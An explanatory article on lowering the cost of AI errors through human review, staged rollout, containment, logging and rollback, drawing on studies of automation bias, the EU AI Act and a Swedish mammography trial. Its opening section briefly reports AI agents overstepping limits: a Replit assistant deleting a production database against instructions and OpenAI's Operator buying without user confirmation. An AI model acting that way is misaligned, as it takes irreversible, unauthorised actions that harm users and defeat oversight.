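# Designing AI systems to lower the cost of being wrong: human review, staged rollout, containment, logging and rollback

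## What makes an error costly, and where a design can intervene

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now assess insurance claims, write and run software, answer questions from the public for city governments and drive cars. All of them make errors, and the harm an error does depends only partly on the system that made it. A clerk who spots a wrong payment before the money leaves can correct it in a few minutes. If the system instead repeats that mistake for a month and the recipients spend the money, the loss may run to millions.

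Engineers can try to make errors rarer, with a better model or longer testing, or accept that some errors will remain and limit the harm they do. Limiting the harm depends mostly on what surrounds the model: who checks an output before it takes effect, how many people a new version reaches at first, what the system has permission to access or change, how soon somebody notices a fault, and whether anyone can undo the result.

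*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents involving AI products that had seemed capable in their developers' internal assessments. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (one that a live service depends on) despite instructions forbidding it. Operator, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on the web, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. These incidents show how much a system's surroundings affect whether its errors can be undone. A shop can usually refund a purchase, but a deleted database can be restored only if a copy exists somewhere the assistant could not reach, and nobody can take back advice that a business has already acted on.

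### Rarer errors and cheaper errors

Better models do help. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning programs that use software tools to act and do not merely produce text. One set of tasks simulated customer service for an airline, with refunds and changed bookings; the other required web browsing and work with files. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks markedly less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the commonest kind. (A language model did the grading, which the team lists as a weakness.)

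However, accuracy rose considerably faster than reliability. The team defines reliability as whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and estimates well how likely it is to be right. Each agent attempted each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, so passing a test once is weak evidence that an agent will pass it again. The result comes from only two sets of tasks and may not hold for agents in general, but it is a reason not to rely on newer models alone.

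The same error rate can be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads its code before running it, but if nobody checks its output before it is used, every failure takes effect.

### Expected harm as a product

Expected harm is the harm from errors averaged over how likely they are. For a system that makes many similar decisions it breaks down into five factors:

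expected harm = decisions per day × share wrong × days until stopped × harm per error × share not repaired

A hypothetical claims system at an insurer or benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, and a fault makes 1 in 10,000 of them wrong. Each wrong decision costs $1,000. The staff stop the fault after two days and recover none of the money, so the share not repaired is 1. The fault causes 100 errors a day, or 200 in total, and $200,000 of harm.

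Reliability engineers already use a similar product. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes how a Google team ranks the risks to its customers' online services. The team first sorted risks by likelihood and impact in a table, but most landed in the same cell ("common, damaging"), and the table did not show whether a rare catastrophe should outrank a frequent nuisance. The team then switched to expected annual loss, which multiplies the total time to detect and repair a failure by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. If a service fails five times a year for a fifth of its users, and each failure takes half an hour to notice and an hour to repair, the loss is equivalent to 90 minutes a year for every user. Brown's formula has no term for repairing the harm afterwards, since nobody can give users back lost time. The claims product needs that extra factor because an agency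 can often correct a wrong decision.

The measures available to a designer act on different factors:

- Human review, in which a person examines an output and can change or stop it before it takes effect, lowers the share of decisions that are still wrong when they take effect. Automated checks do the same with a program in the person's place.
- Staged rollout, the release of a new version to a small share of cases first, lowers the number of decisions exposed to a fault.
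- Containment sets technical limits on what a system can reach, spend or change, and so lowers the harm per error.
- Logging, the keeping of records of what the system did, shortens the days until someone stops the fault, provided that someone or something examines the records.
- Rollback returns software, a model or data to an earlier recorded state. Compensation offsets an effect that nobody can reverse, as a refund does. Both lower the share not repaired.

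The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the rest of the claims example alone.

| Measure | Change in the claims system | Errors that take effect | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 200 | $200,000 |
| Better model | 1 decision in 20,000 is wrong | 100 | $100,000 |
| Human review or automated checks | Checks stop 80% of errors | 40 | $40,000 |
| Staged rollout | The faulty version handles 1% of cases | 2 | $2,000 |
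| Containment | No error can cost more than $250 | 200 | $50,000 |
| Logging with alerts | Staff stop the fault after six hours | 25 | $25,000 |
| Rollback or compensation | The agency makes good 70% of the harm | 200 | $60,000 |

The sizes of the improvements are invented, so the order of the results is not a ranking of the measures. But halving any factor halves the harm, so a designer should look for the factor that is easiest to halve, which may not be the error rate.

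The cost of a safeguard can change the answer. Suppose the agency hires people to review every claim, at one minute each. Over the two days they spend about 33,000 hours to prevent $160,000 of harm, or about $4.80 per hour of work, and on days without a fault they prevent nothing. Such review makes sense only if errors are far more common or expensive than in the example, or if reviewers can check only the claims most likely to be wrong. In discussing the Google ranking, Brown similarly warns that a team should not prioritize its engineering work by expected loss alone, because the cost of each remedy matters too.

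### Where the product misleads

Two systems can both cause an average of $200,000 in harm but differ greatly in their worst cases. One makes 200 errors of $1,000 each. Another does no harm 999 times in 1,000 and $200 million of damage the other time, which might put the agency out of business. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar problem with their safety score, which multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach and subtracts the result from 1. They weight a minor breach at 0.25 and a grave one at 1, so an agent with a minor breach in 4 tasks out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a grave breach in 1 task out of 100. The team therefore keeps safety out of its overall reliability average and treats it as a separate, hard constraint. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion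 flight hours, regardless of how the average flight goes. A claims agency would likewise want a limit on the harm from any single event, in addition to its figure for expected harm.

The factors can also depend on one another, and then multiplying their averages gives the wrong total. Suppose the claims system has two equally likely faults. One causes 10 errors a day and lasts one day, and the other causes 190 errors a day and lasts three days. The averages are still 100 errors a day and two days, and multiplying them still gives an expected cost of $200,000. The correct figure is $290,000, because the worse fault also lasts longer. If staff instead caught the worse fault after one day and the milder one after three, the expected cost would be $110,000.

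A measure that improves one factor may worsen another. At 1% of cases, the faulty claims version makes one error a day, which is much harder to notice than 100. If the staff now need 20 days to find the fault, the harm is $20,000 and the rollout is still well worth having. If they need 200 days, the harm is back at $200,000. Repairs carry risks too. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recounts a global YouTube outage during which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which failed to end the outage and caused another problem. Google's engineers concluded that a remedy's risk should be in proportion to the outage's severity. One flaw can also disable several safeguards together, in which case the product of their separate success rates overstates how well the design works.

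Some harms can't sensibly be priced. Losing the $1,000 in the example is a nuisance to one claimant, but another may miss the rent and lose their home, which a late payment won't restore. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) discusses the same difficulty with damaged landscapes. Restoration may cost too much or take too long, and even a good copy may lack what people valued in the original, as a skilled forgery does. For a disclosed medical record or a wrongful accusation of fraud, a dollar figure for "share not repaired" would be close to arbitrary, so it is more honest to list such harms separately.

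Even where prices exist, cost estimates rest on rough inputs. Brown notes that engineers usually rely on intuition and experience to estimate how often a failure will occur and how long it will last, and advises them to aim for the right order of magnitude. That is precise enough to tell a $2,000 problem from a $200,000 one, but not to choose between $40,000 and $50,000.

### Why a reversible choice is worth paying for

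In the product, repair comes after an error. Economists have shown that being able to reverse a choice is valuable even before anyone knows whether it was an error, as long as they expect to learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached it independently the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that a government can develop now or later. Because development is permanent, only preserving the land keeps both options open.

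The same argument applies to the claims agency. Suppose it must decide whether to close the office where staff process claims by hand. Closure would be effectively permanent because the experienced staff would leave. It would save $10 million in the first year. After that, its value would depend on how well the automated system handles unusual claims, which nobody yet knows. Closure is equally likely to bring a further gain of $60 million or a loss of $40 million. All these figures are relative to keeping the office open.

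If the agency closes the office now, it can expect 10 + (½ × 60) − (½ × 40) = $20 million. That is better than never closing it, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favors closure. But suppose the agency can wait a year and will know by then how well the system performs. It forgoes the first $10 million, then closes the office if the system performs well and keeps it open if not, so it can expect (½ × 60) + (½ × 0) = $30 million. Waiting is therefore worth $10 million more in expectation than closing now.

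The gain comes from being able to choose after learning. An agency that waited a year and learned nothing could expect only $10 million from closing then, compared with $30 million if it waited and learned. Economists call the $20 million difference the quasi-option value, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines as the value of learning when the decision is postponed. It can never be negative, because the agency is free to ignore what it learns. Acting at once can still be the better choice. If closure had saved $25 million in the first year instead of $10 million, closing at once would have been worth $35 million, against $30 million for waiting.

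How much reversibility matters in practice is an open question, and there are few estimates. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, report a study of a national park in Thailand where the option value was only 1.6% of the total value at stake, but it changed the decision on one of four plots from development to preservation. A study of forests in Costa Rica, described in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, found that the effect mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. For a designer, this probably means that reversibility decides close calls and seldom outweighs a large, known benefit.

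Waiting has no such value when it yields no new information, and it can do permanent harm. In the OECD chapter's example, delaying climate policy avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers a case closer to AI, in which only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and shows that the argument for holding back can then disappear. A claims agency learns little about an automated system it never runs, but it can run one without closing the manual office. If it lets the system decide a small share of claims while the staff stay in their jobs, it can get most of the information and still withdraw the system.

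## Human review before an output takes effect

Human review is already routine in many jobs. A claims officer confirms a payment, and a radiologist signs a report that software has drafted.

The case for reviewing outputs before they take effect depends on five conditions: the reviewer can recognize a wrong output, pays enough attention to notice it, has time to check, has the authority to stop the action, and does not spoil many correct outputs. If any of the first four is only partly met, review stops fewer errors than its designers expect. If the fifth is not met, the system may do more harm with a reviewer than without one.

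### The break-even condition

Reviewers fix some wrong decisions and overturn some right ones. Review lowers expected harm when

share wrong × share of those corrected × loss per wrong decision > share right × share of those wrongly overturned × loss per wrongful overturn + cost of reviewing one decision

In the claims system, 100 of the 1,000,000 daily decisions are wrong. Suppose the reviewers correct half of these and overturn only 0.1% of the correct decisions. Each day, they would fix 50 errors and introduce about 1,000. If each error costs $1,000, they would prevent $50,000 of harm a day and cause about $1 million, not counting their wages.

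To break even, reviewers could overturn at most 50 of the 999,900 correct decisions, or about 0.005% (1 in 20,000). This limit rises quickly as errors become more common. The table's figures hold if reviewers correct half of all errors, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and review itself is free.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors corrected per million decisions | Break-even share of correct decisions overturned |
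|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 3 | 167,000 | 25% |

Review becomes harder to justify as a system improves. A reviewer who overturns 1% of correct outputs helps a great deal when the system errs one time in ten, but introduces more errors than they correct when it errs one time in a thousand.

The two losses are often unequal, and a designer can make them more so. Suppose the claims reviewers can only hold a payment for a second review, not reject it, and the second review reliably releases valid claims after a one-day delay that costs each claimant $10. The 1,000 mistaken holds then cost about $10,000 a day, compared with $50,000 of prevented harm (still leaving out wages). For an irreversible action such as deleting a database, missing an error may do thousands of times as much harm as pausing needlessly, so even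 a reviewer who raises many false alarms is worth having.

### Seeing the error

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong.

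Online workers who checked figures for errors caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, such as one for another year. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions of a valid figure, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Trained auditors might do better. Still, a claims reviewer would presumably notice a payment of $1,000 entered as $10,000 more readily than one that breaches an exclusion in the policy. A capable AI system probably misapplies rules more often than it mistypes figures.

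### Attention and automation bias

Once a machine has given an answer, reviewers may not look for errors they could have found. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group rated 45.5% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the least experienced 19.8%.

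*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and therefore treats the result as a measure of how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, rather than of any tool in use. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later images, probably a far higher error rate than in any product a hospital would keep. It's unclear which way this biases the result, because radiologists might be less watchful if errors were rarer.

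A more recent pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, tested a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026) reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI. In the 14 cases where the AI overlooked a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they examined these images a little less closely. However, in the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Reviewers who concentrate on what a system has flagged are less likely to notice a problem it has missed.

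Written advice from language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

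Some cases mislead people and software alike, so a reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion is not always showing automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors in Spain. An AI assistant produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them only in some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall the assistant helped, as doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. An experiment such as the one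 by Dratsch and colleagues, which had no unaided group, can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the difficulty of the case.

Some reviewers judge a case correctly but still let a wrong AI output change what they do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do next for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the recommendation to follow a wrong AI estimate.

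### Time and authority

After the first few screens, participants in the emissions experiment took 48 seconds on average to check a figure. At that pace, the claims agency would need about 1,700 full-time reviewers to check every claim.

An agency in this position will be tempted to give each reviewer less time. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had to decide quickly. More time may help, but their own evidence is mixed. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, but an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics linked more time to both higher accuracy and more needless corrections. Approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse an AI agent's next action, create similar time pressure when dozens arrive in an afternoon.

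A reviewer can also make the right decision in time and still fail to stop the action. In October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. The principal's letter to families said the school district's safety department had reviewed the alert and canceled it after confirming there was no weapon. But the principal had missed the cancellation, BBC News reported, and she passed the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon. He said officers had pointed guns at him.

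By this account, the reviewers did their job, but the alert had also reached the principal, who could set off a police response without their agreement. A cancellation stops the action only if nobody else can act on the alert first, or if the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert and blocks the call to police. Holding alerts back for review would give a real gunman however many extra seconds the reviewers need. The school district therefore faces the same comparison as the claims agency, with far higher stakes on both sides.

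### Correct outputs that reviewers spoil

One figure in the emissions experiment, taken from a BlackBerry report, was correct, but participants could recognize this only if they knew two different ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Most of them (79%) flagged it as wrong. The table was unusually hard, so this rate is not typical, but even a rate a hundred times lower would be far above the 0.005% that the claims system can tolerate.

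People overrule a machine less often when doing so takes a little extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure. These participants flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, with no clear difference after adjustment. The paper presents the extra work mainly as a danger because it makes people accept more errors, but four of the seven scored figures in the study were wrong. In a system with rare errors, a drop in needless corrections would matter far more than a few extra misses, so requiring some extra work would probably help.

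*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve on a machine's decisions. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

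On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, a measure that puts different kinds of score on one scale). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

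Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that illustrates the split with two tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so for every 100 reviews people introduced four more errors than they corrected. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI, but the experiments did not test this.

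If the explanation is right, expert reviewers become scarcer as models improve, which weakens the argument for review. A 2024 trial with 50 doctors fits this pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74% for doctors without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a trial with one of them might have a different result.

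These averages do not show whether review lowers expected harm. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or something similar, which counts every error equally. A claims reviewer who overturns a few sound decisions but stops a mistaken $200 million payment lowers accuracy but prevents far more harm than they cause. About 85% of the results also came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and results varied widely even among similar tasks.

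### Loss of skill

Relying on a machine may erode a reviewer's ability to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software to mark possible polyps. They compared, before and after the software's introduction, colonoscopies that the doctors performed without it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports this drop. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

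A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations at first, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

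The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors still used the software on some patients but not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial was also fairly small, so its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

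So loss of skill is plausible but unproven. Reviewers who work with an AI system every day resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones, which is a reason to take the Polish result seriously. If claims reviewers lost a similar proportion of their ability, they would correct about 39 errors a day instead of 50, and review would do more harm than good if they overturned more than 0.004% of correct decisions. An agency that measured its reviewers only when the system was new would miss this decline.

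### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or judge whether people are creditworthy. The claims system would probably count if it decided claims for public benefits, but not if it handled car insurance.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

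For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. For other systems, it does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. It also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and no maximum share of correct outputs that an overseer may wrongly overrule.

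The duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

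### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objected to rules of this type before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies assign them. In his view, requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It can also let the agency and its supplier blame the official who was supposed to catch the problem. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that its proposed oversight works.

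Defenders of oversight can reply that the abilities reviewers lack depend on circumstances, and that training, feedback and better interfaces can supply them. Dratsch has proposed three such measures, published by the Radiological Society of North America: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

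There is little evidence on whether training helps. In the Pakistani trial, bad advice still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. But both groups were trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Giving reviewers feedback looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. With this feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither result differed clearly from zero. Feedback appeared to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, results were clearly worse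 without feedback (g = −0.31) and better with it (g = 0.30), though the second estimate had a wide margin of error.

None of the experiments in the set had varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Feedback is also harder to give outside a laboratory. A claims reviewer who wrongly approves a payment may never hear about it, and Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback teaches people little.

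The best direct evidence on interface design comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial from June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light color showing three other language models' confidence in the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of that gain may come from the other models' ratings rather than from closer attention by the doctors, which would make the trial partly evidence for automated checks.

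Showing people the AI's reasoning has worked less well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect across their experiments. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, access to the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers on doctors, although the estimates were very imprecise.

An agency might instead choose reviewers by their attitude toward AI. In the emissions experiment, participants who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors. But they also flagged more correct figures as wrong, which would be a drawback with a system that is nearly always right. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, though the sum may have been too small to matter.

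The bird classifiers show that people can oversee AI in some cases, so Green's claim is too strong if it means that they can't do so at all. His demand for proof is harder to answer, because nearly all the favorable results come from laboratories where errors were common, while a reviewer of a mature system may see one error in thousands of cases. An agency can measure its own reviewers by mixing in cases whose right answer it knows. With about 100 planted errors, it could estimate to within ten percentage points what share of errors its reviewers correct, provided that the planted errors are the kinds the system makes.

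The overturn rate takes more work to measure. For the claims agency to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.005%, its reviewers would have to pass about 60,000 correct decisions without overturning one. That would take 1,000 hours at a minute each, and most groups of reviewers would probably overturn at least one. The agency could raise the limit by choosing which claims a person sees, much as some breast-screening programs use AI to decide which scans need a second reader. If one in ten of the decisions that reach the reviewers is wrong, they can overturn up to 5.6% of the correct ones before review does more harm than good, leaving aside their wages.

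## Sending only some cases to a human

Selective review sends a person only the cases that a rule or score marks as doubtful or dangerous. The system's decisions on the rest take effect without review. An insurer might refer every claim above $50,000 (a rule) or every claim that the system estimates it has more than a 1% chance of getting wrong (a score).

A random audit also covers only part of the output, but its purpose is to give the agency an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all decisions. In the claims system, a random 1% of a day's decisions would contain one of the 100 errors on average, so the audit would prevent almost none of them. Selective review can't provide the same estimate, because nobody checks the cases whose scores let them skip review.

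### When to refer a case

C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The machines in question classified patterns such as printed characters, and each refusal had a fixed cost. Chow showed that a machine should refuse when its probability of error is greater than the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error. When refusal means handing the case to a fallible person, the same reasoning gives a more general rule:

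refer a case when expected loss from acting on the output > cost of review + expected loss after review

Suppose a one-minute review of a claim costs an agency 50 cents and a wrong decision costs $1,000. If reviewers never made mistakes, the agency should refer any claim with more than a 0.05% chance of being wrong. But suppose its reviewers correct only half of the errors they see and overturn 0.1% of correct decisions. For a claim with probability *p* of being wrong, review then prevents an average of *p* × ½ × $1,000 of harm and costs an average of 50 cents plus (1 − *p*) × 0.001 × $1,000. The benefit exceeds the cost only when *p* is above about 0.3%, so the agency's threshold for referring claims should be six times as high as it would be with perfect reviewers.

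If acting on a wrong output costs $100,000 and wrongly overturning a correct one still costs $1,000, the threshold drops to 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

The threshold also depends on how often reviewers catch each kind of error. In the emissions experiment, online workers caught 82% of typos but only 31% of misapplied definitions. If claims reviewers caught typos and misreadings of the rules at those same rates, they should be sent a claim with a suspected typo when its chance of being wrong is above 0.18%, but a claim with a suspected misreading only when that chance is above 0.48%.

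### Learning to defer

A score based only on the system's confidence ignores the fact that reviewers handle some kinds of cases better than others. Suppose the claims system gets 5% of disability claims and 2% of travel claims wrong, and human review changes those error rates to 6% and 0.5%. Using a confidence score would send reviewers the disability claims first, where they introduce more errors than they correct, and leave the travel claims to the system.

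Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a remedy called learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Developers train the model both to decide cases and to choose which ones to hand to a person, using records of what people decided in the same cases. The model can then learn to hand over the travel claims and keep the disability claims. Because it learns both tasks together, it can also get better at the cases people handle badly, even if it becomes less accurate on those it will hand over anyway.

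The method needs data that many organizations don't have. To learn where reviewers miss errors, the claims agency needs examples of reviewers checking wrong decisions, along with the right answers. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to read a million claims to see 100 errors. Planting errors would help, but the results go out of date as staff leave, gain experience or lose skill.

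### What the score has to achieve

Suppose the agency uses its score to send 1% of decisions, or 10,000 claims a day, to reviewers, and these claims contain 80 of the day's 100 errors. The same reviewers correct 40 errors and introduce about 10. The work takes 167 hours a day, which requires about 21 people, and costs $5,000. After subtracting that cost, review saves about $25,000 a day. The table compares this with other arrangements.

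| Claims that reviewers read each day | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 10,000, chosen by a good score | 80 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 10,000, chosen by a weak score | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000, chosen by a score no better than chance | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 110 |

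The reviewers are equally good in every row, and only the claims they see differ. The 10,000 referred claims would have to contain at least 30 of the 100 errors to make up for both the errors the reviewers introduce and their wages.

A score can fall from the third row to the last without anyone noticing. Suppose the agency changes an eligibility rule in January, but the system learned from last year's claims. It applies the old rule with full confidence, so the score misses most of the resulting errors and few of them reach a reviewer. The reviewers still receive their 10,000 claims a day and find few errors, so the system appears to be working well.

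A random audit of the unreferred claims would eventually reveal the problem. If auditors read 1,000 of them a day and recognized every error, they would find one about every 50 days when the score works and one every 10 days when it is no better than chance. On average, the fault would cause nearly 1,000 errors before they found the first. A rule that doesn't depend on the system's confidence, such as referring every large payment, protects against the most expensive of these errors from the first day.

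### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

Sweden has tested selective review on real patients. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later study from Norway.

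The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the mammogram and the readers missed them, while others grew later. The table combines the trial's main results with the numbers of women, which The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives, and the numbers of interval cancers, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rates of cancers found at screening come from *Augmentation or erosion?*

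| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading. Having a single radiologist read every examination would have reduced reading by about 50%, so the AI group got most of the reduction possible without leaving examinations unread.

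The trial was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the interval-cancer rate with AI support was at most 20% higher than with double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI support met the trial's criterion. However, the interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University, which ran the trial, nevertheless announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

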